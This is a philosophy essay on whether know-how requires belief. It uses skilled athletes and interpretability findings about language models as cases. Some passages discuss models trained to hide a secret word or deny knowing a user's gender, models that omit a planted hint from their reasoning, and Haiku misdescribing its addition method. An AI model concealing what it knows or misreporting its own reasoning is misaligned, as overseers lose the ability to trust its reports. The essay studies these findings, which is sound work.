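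Their evidence includes a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert. Participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth said there were cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started, and the sixth corrected this. After a ten-minute distraction, over 90% could recall the correction, but 90% still referred to the paint or the gas somewhere in their answers. For instance, one person wrote "Burning paint" when asked about the toxic fumes. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that the participants believed both the original report and its correction, and that they drew on the original report when answering questions about causes.

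This is a human counterpart to the model that denies a fact about the world and relies on it anyway. The evidence is not conclusive, because someone who has to explain the fumes may mention paint only because no other cause is available. Bendaña and Mandelbaum also assume that people believe any proposition they rely on in a real inference, as opposed to a hypothetical one. Anyone who thinks belief requires more than this can accept the results and reject the conclusion.

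They also cite an experiment by Edward Vul and Harold Pashler, who asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked them again without warning. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess, particularly after a three-week delay. If people used all of their information the first time, a second guess should only add noise. Separate stores of information would explain the result, but so would a single store from which people draw a different sample each time. Similarly, Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000), in *Knowledge partitioning*, found that experts predicting the spread of bush fires were usually accurate but sometimes made large errors. The paper's explanation, given in its title, is that expertise can be partitioned and its use can depend on context.

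Fragmentation allows contradictory beliefs to coexist but doesn't explain how people acquire them so easily. Mandelbaum (2014), in *Thinking is Believing*, defends an answer from Spinoza that the psychologist Daniel Gilbert revived. On the more familiar "Cartesian" theory, a person first considers a proposition and then accepts or rejects it, using the same mental process for both. On the Spinozan theory, considering a proposition is believing it. Rejecting it is a separate, later process that takes effort, so it fails more often when people are tired or busy. Belief here comes in degrees, and Mandelbaum claims roughly that merely thinking of a proposition raises a person's confidence in it enough to affect behaviour, given suitable desires.

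Gilbert's experiments support the asymmetry between accepting and rejecting. In another study that Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite, people drew inferences from information that the experimenters had told them beforehand was false. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think the Spinozan theory best explains such findings but acknowledge that it is still controversial.

If the theory is right, it easily explains why a batter believes that he watches the ball onto the bat. Coaches have told him to do so since he was a child, and he would have had to make an effort not to believe that he does. The theory is much less helpful in explaining how he could also believe that his eyes jump ahead of the ball. To acquire that belief, he would have to have had the thought, at least unconsciously, and the jump itself is no evidence that he has.

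### Whether contradictory beliefs make skill irrational

One way to explain Brownstein and Michaelson's doubt about extending this view from prejudice to skill is that believing a proposition and its opposite looks irrational, but hitting a fastball doesn't. The professor who praises student athletes but treats them as slow is doing something badly, so it makes sense to trace her behaviour to a defect in her beliefs, whereas it seems odd to explain a batter's success by the same defect.

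The objection confuses Ron's beliefs as a whole with the beliefs he plays by. His moves are rational given those beliefs, and the contradiction between them and his advice doesn't affect which moves he chooses. His beliefs as a whole have a fault, but it appears in what he tells his classmates.

A divided mind can be better than a unified one. For example, a batter might well hit worse if he let his coach's description control his eyes. Egan argues that people who can't help forming some beliefs unreliably do well to confine them, so that those beliefs affect fewer inferences and less behaviour. When the evidence supports *p*, someone who believes *p* in one fragment and has no opinion in another is doing better than someone who believes the opposite in every fragment. If the Spinozan theory is true, people form many bad beliefs, so confining them is even more useful.

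So contradictory beliefs are compatible with skill. It is harder for the first view to explain why the contradiction lasts. Egan describes a friend who, when a power cut turned off his television, went upstairs to check his email on the computer. When the computer didn't start, he slapped his forehead. The slap is good evidence that he had believed all along that computers need electricity, since the belief began to guide his behaviour as soon as the situation brought it to mind.

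Nothing similar happened to most of Reed and colleagues' students, who misdescribed their own gaze right after a catch even though they had been attending to it. The skill and the report concerned the same eye movement, a few seconds apart, yet the supposed true belief did not correct the false one. A defender of fragmentation can say that the two stores are unusually isolated from each other. But the more isolated the store that guides the catch is, the less it resembles the friend's belief about computers.

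### Separate stores in a language model

On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, a language model could have more than one store even though it has one set of weights, because they distinguish stores by patterns of access. They see no important difference between two databases and a single database of which only half is available at a time. A model's weights are fixed while it answers, but different prompts activate different features. The prompt therefore plays much of the role that location played for Lewis.

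The first view can explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku says it carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59. On this view, the sum activates the features that estimate a total and look up a last digit. Being asked how it got the answer resembles being questioned by a teacher, and activates what the model learned from written explanations, in which people carry the 1. Haiku uses one store of information to add and another to explain, so neither output has to be a pretence.

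This makes a testable prediction. People doing mental arithmetic often estimate first and correct afterwards, and some human writing describes this. If someone asked Haiku about its method in a conversation about mental shortcuts, it should be more likely to mention an estimate, even though the features that compute the sum stay the same. Such a change would also count against treating a better answer as insight, since Haiku might have borrowed the new account from human writing just as it did the old one.

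Attributing a belief to a model is easier to justify when the belief concerns a fact about the world. Cywiński and colleagues, for example, trained a model to give advice suited to women. The single belief that the user is a woman would explain both the model's answers to new questions and its errors. A man who asked about iron, exercise and posture should get advice that is wrong in the same way each time. If the model had learned hundreds of separate habits instead, we would have no reason to expect either pattern.

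The view also explains what it means for a model to believe something but not say it. The information is in a store that guides the model's actions but not in the one that guides its answer. Lucille is a human example, and some models likewise respond differently to an open question and a leading one. They leave a planted hint out of their reasoning but admit to noticing it when asked directly. Not noticing the hint would explain why they left it out, but not why they later admit to having noticed it.

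A model's activations while it talks can help to distinguish this kind of case from concealment. Cywiński and colleagues' model with a secret word fits the idea of shifting stores quite well, since its activations usually revealed the word while it was giving hints but hardly ever while it was refusing to say it. The gender model fits less well, because its activations still carried the user's gender when it denied knowing it. It could be compared to Ron, who plays and advises at once, but its training rewarded the denial, and an agent that is hiding something needs only one map. The denial would support fragmented belief only if it were sincere, or whatever the equivalent is for a model.

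The Spinozan theory adds little here and may count too many representations as beliefs. Its evidence concerns how tired or distracted people process sentences, and separate experiments would have to test whether language models also accept propositions more easily than they reject them. If representing a proposition were enough to believe it, a model that represented "the user is a woman" in order to reject it would also believe it. Finding the proposition in the model's activations would then be enough to establish belief, regardless of how the model used it.

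### When the belief is about the model's own method

The features Haiku uses in addition represent numbers, but intellectualism requires a belief about the method. The attribution graph shows Haiku using its two-path method, but no feature that represents the method or represents Haiku as using it. Ron's case is easier to interpret because his moves depend on beliefs about chess, which is also the subject of his advice.

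Stanley and Williamson's practical mode of presentation could fill this gap. A mode of presentation is the form in which a proposition is presented to someone, who may believe it in one form and not recognise it in another. In an example from Glick's *Practical modes of presentation*, John believes that a certain man's pants are on fire without believing that his own are, although he is that man. He might be looking at a reflection. He is mistaken about who the man is, but he hasn't contradicted himself.

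Glick reconstructs a similar argument of Stanley's for skilled action. A pianist plays a difficult passage and thinks of her finger movements as *these* movements. Later she reads an exact description of which fingers pressed which keys and when, and it surprises her. She could even reject it while still believing, of the same movements, that this is how to play the passage. A batter might likewise be right about *this* way of hitting but wrong about which description fits it. On this account, his two beliefs don't need separate stores, because he is thinking of one way of hitting in two forms without realising that they match.

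Intellectualists have trouble dropping the requirement that the knowledge be in a practical form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Mary, a skilled swimmer whose body is unchanged but who has forgotten how she swims. She watches a recording of herself swimming the day before and learns that this is how she is able to swim. If someone threw her into a pool, she would still drown. She knows the right proposition about her present abilities, but not in a form she can use.

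Critics have complained that this form is obscure and that explaining it requires the know-how it was supposed to explain. Carlotta Pavese replies by modelling it on a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations a system can perform and specifies how to combine them. On her account, to represent a task practically is to represent its parts and their combination through instructions one can carry out. This doesn't require a body, and Glick also points out that bodily sensation can't be what makes a thought practical, since people know how to do calculations.

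At first sight, Pavese's proposal suits a language model better than it suits a batter. Haiku adds by estimating a size, looking up a last digit and combining the two, and it can do all three. One could then say that its weights contain a practical representation of how to add, which its verbal explanation fails to match. But a program is usually a set of instructions that some other part of a system reads and follows. As far as the graph shows, the two paths in Haiku run without anything reading a description of them. If running a procedure were enough for believing that it is a way to get the result, a pocket calculator would have beliefs about how it adds.

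Glick's main objection applies even if practical thoughts exist. The pianist can think of her movements as *these* movements only because she can perform them, and she can perform them because she knows how to play the passage. Her know-how may therefore be what makes the thought possible. Intellectualists need the thought to be part of her know-how, and Glick finds no argument for this in Stanley's work. Similarly, even if Haiku had a state with the content "this is how I add", that would not show that an implicit belief guides its addition, because the state might depend on the skill without guiding it.

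## The second view: the model has a skill and no belief

McLeod and Maass built an artificial network that reaches a falling ball by the same strategy as human fielders. It would be odd to say that the network believes this is a way to catch, because its connection strengths and the changing angle explain every move it makes. If Reed and colleagues are right about where fielders store the strategy, the same sort of explanation should work for them. They would have a skill and a false opinion about how it works, with no true opinion underneath.

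This view is simpler than the first. When a batter says his eyes stay on the ball, we can accept that he believes it without also crediting him with the opposite belief.

Batters' eyes jump earlier when they don't know which pitch is coming, so hitting can't be a mere reflex. Something in the batter must carry information about the situation and use it. Defenders of the second view accept this but deny that the state carrying the information is a belief, so they have to explain what a belief has that this state lacks.

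### Rules that a speaker follows but does not believe

English speakers say "look it up" and never "look up it", although "look up the word" is fine. Few could state the rule, which is roughly that a pronoun has to come before "up". If asked how they know "look up it" is wrong, they say it sounds wrong.

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, discusses speakers like these. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that a speaker's mind stores the rules of her grammar. A stored rule helps produce her belief that a sentence is ungrammatical, but she doesn't believe the rule. Stich calls the state that stores it subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief. He thinks such states lack two marks of belief.

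One is access, meaning that a normal, cooperative adult who believes something and is paying attention will generally say so when asked. Speakers don't assent to the rules of their own grammar in this way. Stich points out that if they did, writing a grammar would be much easier.

The other is inferential promiscuity, which means that almost any belief can help a person infer almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose a linguist believes that if a certain rule belongs to English grammar, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she also believes that the rule belongs to English grammar, she will probably conclude that he is mistaken. But if her mind merely uses the rule when she speaks, she won't conclude anything about him.

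Subdoxastic states are just as restricted in what can produce them. In experiments by Bela Julesz, people saw two copies of a random pattern of dots, one with each eye. When Julesz shifted a patch of dots sideways in one copy, the patch seemed to stand in front of the rest or behind it. The visual system must register the shift, but the state that registers it leads only to a narrow range of beliefs, mostly about depth. A person could come to *believe* that the dots had shifted by hearing it from a friend or reading it off an instrument, but Stich thinks it likely that no belief could lead her by inference to the visual state.

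The batter's case looks similar. Suppose his coach announces a fine for anyone whose eyes leave the ball before contact. If the batter believed that his own eyes jumped ahead, he would expect to be fined. But he sincerely says that they don't, so he presumably won't expect a fine, and whatever controls his eyes won't change his mind.

### Blocked access and beliefs formed on the spot

A state may be a belief even if the person who has it doesn't report it. Psychoanalysts describe unconscious beliefs that some mechanism keeps a person from acknowledging. Stich has qualms about psychoanalysis, but he allows that we might call a state a belief if we had evidence that something was actively blocking access to it. He is much more reluctant to call a state a belief if it is by nature impossible to report.

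This matters for the language model that Cywiński and colleagues trained to give advice suited to a user's gender. They also trained it to deflect direct questions, so the training may have blocked a report that the model could otherwise have given. If so, its denial is a poor reason to call the underlying state subdoxastic. For Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it adds, nobody has found a mechanism that suppresses a true description, and nothing in Haiku's ordinary training would obviously have taught it to suppress one. The second view is therefore more plausible for Haiku's method of addition than for the other model's information about its user.

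A correct answer to a direct question can also mislead, because the person may form the belief only when asked. In another of Stich's examples, the psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of the same face, one retouched to enlarge the pupils. The men found the retouched face more attractive but could not say why. Some might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them. Stich thinks the question would have led them to form a new belief, whereas asking someone for her mother's maiden name brings to mind a belief she already had.

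The same could be true of models that don't mention a planted hint but admit to noticing it when asked. The hint is still in the conversation when the question comes, so the model can process it again and only then form something like a belief about it. On the first view, the model already had the belief in another store and retrieves it when asked. The model's admission doesn't settle whether it had that belief when it gave its original answer.

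### Aliefs

In 2008, another philosopher, Tamar Gendler, introduced a different substitute for belief, called an alief. A visitor who walks out onto a glass platform above a canyon may tremble even though she is sure it will hold her. Gendler attributes the trembling to an alief, an automatic cluster of how the situation seems, a feeling about it and a readiness to act. Unlike the visitor's belief that she is safe, her alief does not respond to evidence about the platform.

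The concept of alief fits the trembling visitor better than the batter. Her trembling is misplaced because it doesn't respond to what she knows, while the batter's eye movements help him because they adjust to what he can expect. The concept fits Haiku's addition even less well, since nothing in the account of its two paths corresponds to a feeling. Gendler's idea is more useful here for the test it suggests, whether a response is sensitive to evidence, than for the state it describes.

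*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, which is about belief rather than know-how, challenges both Gendler's test and Stich's test of promiscuity. It argues that we overestimate the sophistication of the states people put into words and underestimate that of the states that guide behaviour without words. Both kinds meet the tests imperfectly, so they are equally good candidates for belief.

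The example of fielders supports this argument on evidence sensitivity. Many fielders say they use the top of the ball's arc to work out where to run, and they still say so after years of setting off before the ball gets there. If insensitivity to evidence means that the state guiding their running is not a belief, it should also count against calling their stated theory a belief. The stated theory does better on promiscuity. A fielder can use his false theory to advise a beginner or argue with a physicist, but there is no sign that he can use the state that guides his running for either.

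### Three objections to a hidden belief

Brownstein and Michaelson grant that there may be good reasons to attribute implicit beliefs in some cases, such as that of the professor who praises student athletes but treats them as intellectually slow. Their three objections are to extending this explanation to skill.

Contradictory beliefs are easiest to hold when they are active at different times, as Lewis's two maps of Princeton were. The batter's two beliefs would have to be active at the same time, because he can tell himself to watch the ball as he steps up to the plate and his eyes will still leave it before he makes contact.

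The best reply is that beliefs can also divide by the kind of behaviour they guide. Egan explains Ron, the chess player who plays well while giving bad advice, in this way. But one of Ron's beliefs guides his own moves and the other guides what he tells his classmates, whereas the batter's beliefs are both about what his eyes do during the same swing, and he is trying to act on the one he avows. An intellectualist could say that the avowed belief guides his effort and his talk, while the hidden one takes over for the last fifth of a second or so. This is consistent, but it puts the boundary between the two beliefs exactly where it has to be to fit the behaviour. Egan worried about this freedom to invent fragments, and the intellectualist's explanation is an example of it unless there is separate evidence that the brain stores the two beliefs apart.

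According to the objection about integration, a hidden belief could guide an intentional swing only by combining with the batter's wish to hit and his beliefs about the pitcher. A belief that well connected should also conflict with his belief that he never takes his eye off the ball. Holding both beliefs should make him irrational, but he seems only misinformed.

Declan Smithies makes a related point about grammar in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Smithies, 2019), which shares its title with Stich's paper. Rationality requires a person's beliefs to cohere with one another, but not with her subdoxastic states. A linguist may have a mistaken theory of a rule she follows perfectly whenever she speaks. She is wrong about English, but she isn't irrational. If the batter is like her, the state that guides his eyes is subdoxastic.

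An intellectualist can reply that the batter thinks of his way of hitting only as *this*, so he can deny a true description of it without being irrational, like John with the burning pants. This seems the best of the intellectualist's three replies. But if the batter can have the thought only as *this*, while he is swinging, he can combine it with few of his other thoughts. The more the reply relies on that isolation to explain why he is rational, the more his belief resembles a subdoxastic state.

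Brownstein and Michaelson's last objection is about updating. Their example is Jennie Finch, an Olympic gold medallist in softball, who struck out the baseball stars Albert Pujols, Mike Piazza and Brian Giles at an exhibition in 2004. Her pitches took about as long to reach the plate as a major-league fastball, so lack of time alone doesn't explain the strikeouts. Finch threw underhand, but hitters rely on cues from a pitcher's movements and the early flight of the ball, and these men had learned theirs from overhand pitchers.

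Someone could have told Pujols how Finch released the ball, how it would move and when it would arrive, and he could have believed all of it and still missed. If beliefs about how to hit were guiding him, we might expect true information about the pitch to improve those beliefs, but he would have needed practice to hit it.

One could reply that beliefs often survive correction, as the report of oil paint seemed to in the warehouse experiment. But the participants could use that report to answer many kinds of questions, which makes it much easier to call it a belief.

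A better reply is that the stars did not know how to hit Finch, so intellectualism correctly implies that they lacked the relevant knowledge. They needed a new belief rather than a correction to their existing beliefs about hitting baseballs, which weren't false. The new belief had to take the practical form that intellectualists think know-how requires, which people acquire through practice. However, this reply concedes that no amount of testimony can produce the belief in that form. Stich found the same restriction on inputs in the visual system, and it is unusual for a belief.

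None of the three objections rules out a hidden belief, but to answer each one the intellectualist has to say that the belief is more isolated than the professor's. Given Stich's distinction, we would expect that isolation in a state that isn't a belief.

### Tacit knowledge as an explanation of skill

Saying that someone has a skill and no belief leaves the skill unexplained. A good explanation should also distinguish a system that has learned a pattern from one that has memorised a list of answers. Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge, developed in the 1980s, does this without appealing to belief. Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) applies it to language models.

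Tacit knowledge lies between two other ways a system can be said to know a rule. One is explicit knowledge, as when a traditional computer program has the rule written out and consults it. The other is mere conformity, where the system's behaviour fits the rule but the system may not use it. For example, a program that sorts pictures of cats from dogs might conform equally well to a rule about ear shape and a rule about pupils, and we can't tell from its answers on ordinary pictures which it uses, if it uses either.

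W. V. Quine raised this problem against Noam Chomsky, who held that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. If many sets of rules fit everything that speakers say, Quine asked, what makes one of them the set that guides them? Davies's answer is that it depends on what causes the behaviour inside the system. He gives three conditions:

1. **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs must represent something, as the words of a question and its answer do.
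2. **Syntactic structure.** Inputs that belong together in meaning must share some property that determines how the system processes them. "Syntactic" here refers to the physical form of the input and has nothing to do with grammar.
3. **Causal systematicity.** Where several inputs and outputs fit a common pattern, a single mechanism must bring about all of them.

Two small systems could both correctly answer the same ten questions about the Eiffel Tower, such as which country it is in, which river is nearby and what language the locals speak.

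The first system has ten separate links, each running from one question to its answer. If an engineer cuts the fourth link, the system gets only the fourth question wrong. In the second system, all ten questions activate one unit that encodes the tower's location, and the system uses this location to look up each answer. If the engineer disables the unit, the system gets all ten questions wrong. If she changes the encoded location from Paris to Berlin, its answers include Germany, the Spree and German.

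Only the second system has tacit knowledge that the tower is in Paris. It contains no written sentence to that effect, but one structure serves the function that such a sentence would serve. The two systems' original answers are identical, but the difference appears when the engineer intervenes. Davies can use this to reply to Quine.

Changing all ten answers isn't quite enough, because switching off either system would do that. The intervention also has to leave other answers unchanged, such as those about Big Ben.

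By this standard, the 28 neurons that Llama uses to add numbers, months and hours alike are promising evidence of tacit knowledge in a language model. Budding relies on a different kind of evidence, and first has to address Davies's own view that networks of this kind don't have tacit knowledge.

### Why Davies thought neural networks would fail

When Davies was writing, many supporters of neural networks were willing to do without tacit knowledge. According to *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990), the standard view among them was that a set of rules, such as a grammar, describes an idealised part of what a network does, but that knowledge of those rules, explicit or tacit, does not explain why the network does it.

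Davies's objection concerned syntactic structure. A traditional program uses the same symbol for coffee in every context, whereas a neural network typically represents a word as a pattern across many units, and that pattern changes with the context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns have no property in common, nothing ensures that the network will process them with the same mechanism, and without a shared mechanism there is no causal systematicity.

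Budding replies that Davies's condition is stricter than necessary. Nearly all language models today are transformers, which convert each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then repeatedly adjust the lists based on the surrounding text. Words with similar meanings get similar lists. Budding proposes that inputs that belong together need only have similar lists, because this similarity can direct them to the same mechanism just as a shared symbol would.

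Her proposal attributes too much to the embedding step. At that first step, a token such as "coffee" gets the same list in every sentence, so for a repeated word a transformer seems to meet even Davies's strict condition. Context changes the list only in later layers. Those layers also have to produce similar lists for different phrases that refer to the same thing, such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron tower on the Champ de Mars", which share few tokens. Even then, similar lists don't guarantee a shared mechanism, because a network can treat two very similar inputs differently. Budding's argument shows that a transformer can have tacit knowledge, but only interventions can show that one does.

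### Evidence from editing stored facts

Budding's main evidence is a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who tried to find where a model stores facts and then change them. To find a fact, they gave the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and corrupted its activations so that it no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the activations piece by piece to see which ones brought back the right answer. The ones that did were in the middle layers, in components that process each token's list of numbers separately.

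The researchers treated such a component as a memory that turns a key into a value. Here the key *k* stands for the Eiffel Tower, and the value *v* for what the model has stored about it. If the matrix *W* contains the component's weights, then *Wk* = *v*. To move the tower to Rome, they calculated a new value *v*\* that would make the model answer "Rome", and then changed the weights. In simplified form, the change is

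*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ

where *u* is a list of numbers chosen so that *u*ᵀ*k* = 1. The new matrix then turns *k* into *v*\*, as intended. For any other key *k*′, the output changes by (*v*\* − *Wk*) multiplied by *u*ᵀ*k*′. A differently worded prompt about the tower should produce a key close to *k*, which makes the multiplier close to 1, so the new fact carries over. If a prompt about another building produces a key for which the multiplier is close to 0, its answer stays as it was.

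The edits mostly behaved this way. The model gave the new location even when asked in paraphrases the researchers had not used to make the edit, and its answers about other subjects changed relatively little. Roughly the same thing happened when the engineer reset the single unit in the second system. Budding concludes that the edited components act as a kind of shared cause, and that the study is compelling but preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge.

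She also cautions that some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases, and that some affected answers they should have left alone. This could be because the researchers missed the shared structure, or because models often use the same neurons for several unrelated purposes, so there is no cleanly separate structure to find.

Peter Hase and colleagues raised a more serious doubt when they repeated the work in 2023. They found that editing other places worked about as well as editing where the restoration method had located the fact. The method may therefore not identify the best place to change a fact, and Budding accepts that it may not reliably locate the structures that Davies's account requires. The knowledge could also be spread over several layers that do much the same job.

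Hase's result points to a gap in the argument from editing. Suppose an engineer takes the first system, with its ten separate links, and adds a unit that detects any mention of the Eiffel Tower and replaces the answer with one suited to Berlin. All ten answers change together, although the system had no shared structure until she added one. A successful edit might likewise create a shared cause rather than reveal an existing one. Switching a structure off is a better test, because it can disrupt many answers at once only if they already depended on that structure. The experiment on Llama's 28 neurons is stronger evidence in this respect, although it concerns addition rather than factual knowledge.

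What counts as one structure is a further question. Tools that break activations into features may find a single feature at one setting and several narrower ones at another. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that researchers needn't assume that one division is the true one, since different divisions may suit different purposes. This doesn't make tacit knowledge arbitrary. If disabling a group of neurons changes all ten answers and leaves others alone, it does so whether we count the group as one part or twenty. But anyone who attributes tacit knowledge to a model should specify which answers depend on the structure and which intervention shows this.

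### Whether tacit knowledge is belief

Budding deliberately leaves open whether tacit knowledge amounts to anything stronger, but she reports the usual reasons for thinking it isn't belief. People are often unaware of what they tacitly know. They use it only for particular purposes, such as forming sentences, whereas they can use a belief in many contexts. Someone may also tacitly know a rule of grammar without having the concepts needed to state it, while believing that Paris is the capital of France seems to require some idea of what a capital is.

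A system can meet Davies's conditions without having any of the features that tacit knowledge is supposed to lack. The second system answers ten questions through one unit, but it might not be able to use the tower's location to plan a journey, and it might not say "Paris" if asked what it believed.

Gilbert Harman took a broader view of belief. He argued that people judge how far away something is by inferring the distance from cues such as texture and overlapping surfaces, in a chain of inference that begins with the stimulation of the retina. There is some reason to call the early states in this chain beliefs, since people use them in inference as they use beliefs.

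Stich grants that the process is inference, but he denies that only beliefs can take part in inference. He also points out that Harman has trouble saying what the perceiver believes. Most people know nothing about their retinas, so she can't believe that hers is being stimulated in a certain way. Harman suggested that the content might be impossible to put into words. Stich thinks it is easy enough to state, and seems mysterious only if we insist that the perceiver believes it. He doesn't think the dispute is just about a word, either. If we stretched "belief" to cover these states, we would need a new term for the states that people can report and reason with freely.

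Stich's two marks usually go together, but a state could have one without the other. Smithies imagines someone whose representation of a grammatical rule combines freely with her beliefs, so that she is disposed to infer that Chomsky is mistaken, although she isn't disposed to judge that the rule is true. He thinks her inference would be irrational and she doesn't believe the rule, whereas someone disposed to judge that the rule is true does believe it, even if she fails to draw the conclusion. For Smithies, then, access to conscious experience is what makes a state a belief.

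That standard would make the second view true of language models too easily. If models have no conscious experience, Smithies would have to say they have no beliefs at all, including the ones they seem to express. Haiku would believe neither that it had carried the 1 nor that it had estimated the total. It would then no longer resemble the batter, who has a false belief alongside a wordless skill. Stich's tests of report and inference are more useful here because researchers can apply them without first settling whether a model is conscious.

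Some philosophers do count the kind of state Davies describes as a belief. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that ordinary speakers have implicit beliefs about what words mean. On their account, which draws on Gareth Evans and Davies, such a belief is encoded in how a speaker's concepts correspond to the words she understands. She can have it without being able to state it and without having the concept of meaning.

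Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have implicit beliefs of this kind. They think any implicit beliefs a model has are about which tokens tend to go together, because it is trained to predict tokens. They add that a model encodes the word "bat" identically whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. This is true of the embedding, but later layers adjust it to the context, and a model can use the result to tell the two meanings apart. Their point about training is harder to answer, because it concerns what the internal states represent, and Davies's conditions require only that the inputs and outputs represent something.

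Adopting Hattiangadi and Schoubye's vocabulary doesn't help the intellectualist. They say that implicit attitudes lack propositional content, which means that no statement captures exactly what the person believes. Intellectualism requires the batter to know a proposition, that *w* is a way for him to hit the ball. We could call his attitude an implicit belief, but without a proposition it would not make his know-how a kind of factual knowledge.

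Tacit knowledge also tends to be about a skill's subject matter rather than the method behind the skill. If Haiku tacitly knows anything when it adds, it knows a fact about arithmetic, such as that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The structure responsible for this knowledge is part of Haiku's method of adding, but Davies's conditions don't make it a representation of that method.

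## The third view: belief is a pattern in what the model does

On the third view, to believe something is to act, react and reason in the ways typical of someone who believes it. Defenders of the first two views disagree about whether a hidden state counts as a belief, but on this view nobody has to find such a state. When an agent's words and behaviour conflict, only part of the pattern is present, and there may be no further fact about what the agent really believes.

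### Beliefs as personality traits

The most detailed version is Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), which compares beliefs to personality traits. A hot-tempered person gets angry at minor provocations, is slow to cool off after a fight, and is easily frustrated. Having a hot temper is nothing more than matching that description. Similarly, someone who believes there is beer in her fridge will look there when she wants one, say so if asked, be surprised to find none, and infer that there is beer in the house.

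These dispositions can be behavioural, phenomenal (about conscious experience, such as surprise) or cognitive (about inferences and new desires). Together they form what Schwitzgebel calls the stereotype for the belief. No single disposition, not even a feeling of assent, is necessary or sufficient for belief. The more of the stereotype a person matches, and the more central those parts are, the more accurate it is to say that she believes. Many people will be somewhere between believing and not believing.

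Some departures from the stereotype for a belief don't count against having it. Joe may be too stingy to admit to a thirsty guest that he has any beer. He still believes he has some, because his silence has an obvious cause and affects only a narrow range of situations. If he denied having beer without such a reason, we would expect him to depart from the stereotype in other situations too, and would conclude that he didn't know the beer was there.

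Cywiński and colleagues' gender model is much like Joe. Its advice fits the belief that the user is a woman. If its training to deflect excuses its denial, as stinginess excuses Joe's, the model comes close to simply having that belief. But Joe's excuse works partly because we can imagine him thinking about his beer while he keeps quiet, and it is unclear what the model's equivalent would be.

### When people don't live by what they say

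Joe is hiding something, but *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2017) describes a harder case, in which the person is sincere. Daniel, a graduate student, says with complete confidence that low-wage workers deserve as much respect as highly paid professionals. He argues with his uncle about this and tips generously. But he defers to doctors and lawyers without thinking, has to work at being nice to restaurant staff, and comes across as condescending when he tries.

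Some philosophers hold that sincere endorsement is enough, or nearly enough, for belief. Saul Kripke proposed that a normal speaker who, on reflection, sincerely assents to a sentence believes it. Tamar Gendler likewise says that people like Daniel believe what they endorse, and attributes their other reactions to alief. But Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that Daniel believes workers deserve equal respect or that he doesn't.

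His argument is unusual because he thinks the facts about Daniel leave the answer open, so philosophers have to choose how to use the word "belief". He argues that it is one of the most important words in philosophy, so it should refer to the most important of the things it could mean, which is how a person acts and reacts in general. "Judgment" can refer to what the person would endorse on reflection. He also thinks that calling Daniel a believer would excuse him too easily.

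That last consideration matters little for a batter, because misdescribing his eye movements doesn't reflect on his character. But Schwitzgebel also points out that we attribute beliefs both to report what people would say and to predict or explain what they do. Usually one attribution serves both purposes. It can't for Daniel, or for someone who agrees that a line segment contains as many points as all of space but regularly draws mathematical conclusions that depend on this being false.

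We could instead say that Daniel has two contradictory beliefs. Schwitzgebel replies that this would be baffling unless we also said which behaviour each belief guides. Egan's atlas does this by pairing every set of beliefs with the behaviour it guides. The two accounts may therefore agree about everything Daniel will do and differ mainly over whether to call each half of the pattern a belief. They differ more if the fragments must correspond to separate stores in the mind, as Bendaña and Mandelbaum think.

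The batter's case differs from Daniel's, despite the resemblance. Deferring to lawyers is typical of someone who thinks lawyers deserve more respect, whereas moving one's eyes ahead of the ball isn't typical of someone who *believes* that his eyes move that way. It is just what would make the belief true. Similarly, a man who snores and denies it doesn't half-believe that he snores. So the batter seems to be an ordinary believer with a false belief about what his eyes do.

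An intellectualist can pick a better proposition, that *this* is a way to hit. Someone who believes that will tend to hit in this way when he wants to hit, and the batter does. But the batter wouldn't recommend the method to a beginner or recognise a description of it. He has one central disposition and lacks many others, so on Schwitzgebel's account he is at best in between believing the proposition and not believing it. That is awkward for intellectualism, because if knowing how to hit requires this belief, the batter should only partly know how to hit, and he is a professional who fully knows how.

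### Belief without a commitment to consciousness

Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of addition raises the same difficulty. It also raises a new one, because Schwitzgebel's stereotypes include conscious experiences. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel concludes that a system with no experiences could be at most an in-between believer. He also expects people to disagree for a long time about whether any AI system is conscious. For practical purposes, he therefore suggests the term "belief\*", which drops the requirement of experience and keeps the rest.

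Two of his conditions for a language model to have the belief\* that P are that it consistently outputs P, or something equivalent, when someone asks about P directly, and that it frequently does so when P is relevant to something else it is writing. A model that denies P fails the first condition. If its other answers rely on P, it may still do much of what a believer would do. So even with consciousness set aside, a model that disavows what it acts on is somewhere between having the belief and lacking it.

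This verdict does not depend on internal structure. Schwitzgebel imagines an alien built as differently from us as possible. It recoils from plaid dungarees, would buy a pair only as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. It seems natural to say that the alien believes they are hideous, whatever is going on inside it. We care what our friends believe because we care what they will do, feel and infer, and the alien is like them in all three.

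Critics such as Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum object that a scientific account of belief should look at the underlying mechanisms. Schwitzgebel answers that personality psychology defines extraversion by what extraverts do and is still scientific. That is a fair defence of the definition, but "in between" describes Haiku's mismatch accurately without explaining it. Finding out why Haiku adds using one method and reports using another still requires the kind of work that Lindsey and colleagues did, even if the results don't settle what Haiku believes.

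### Interpreting a model as a rational agent

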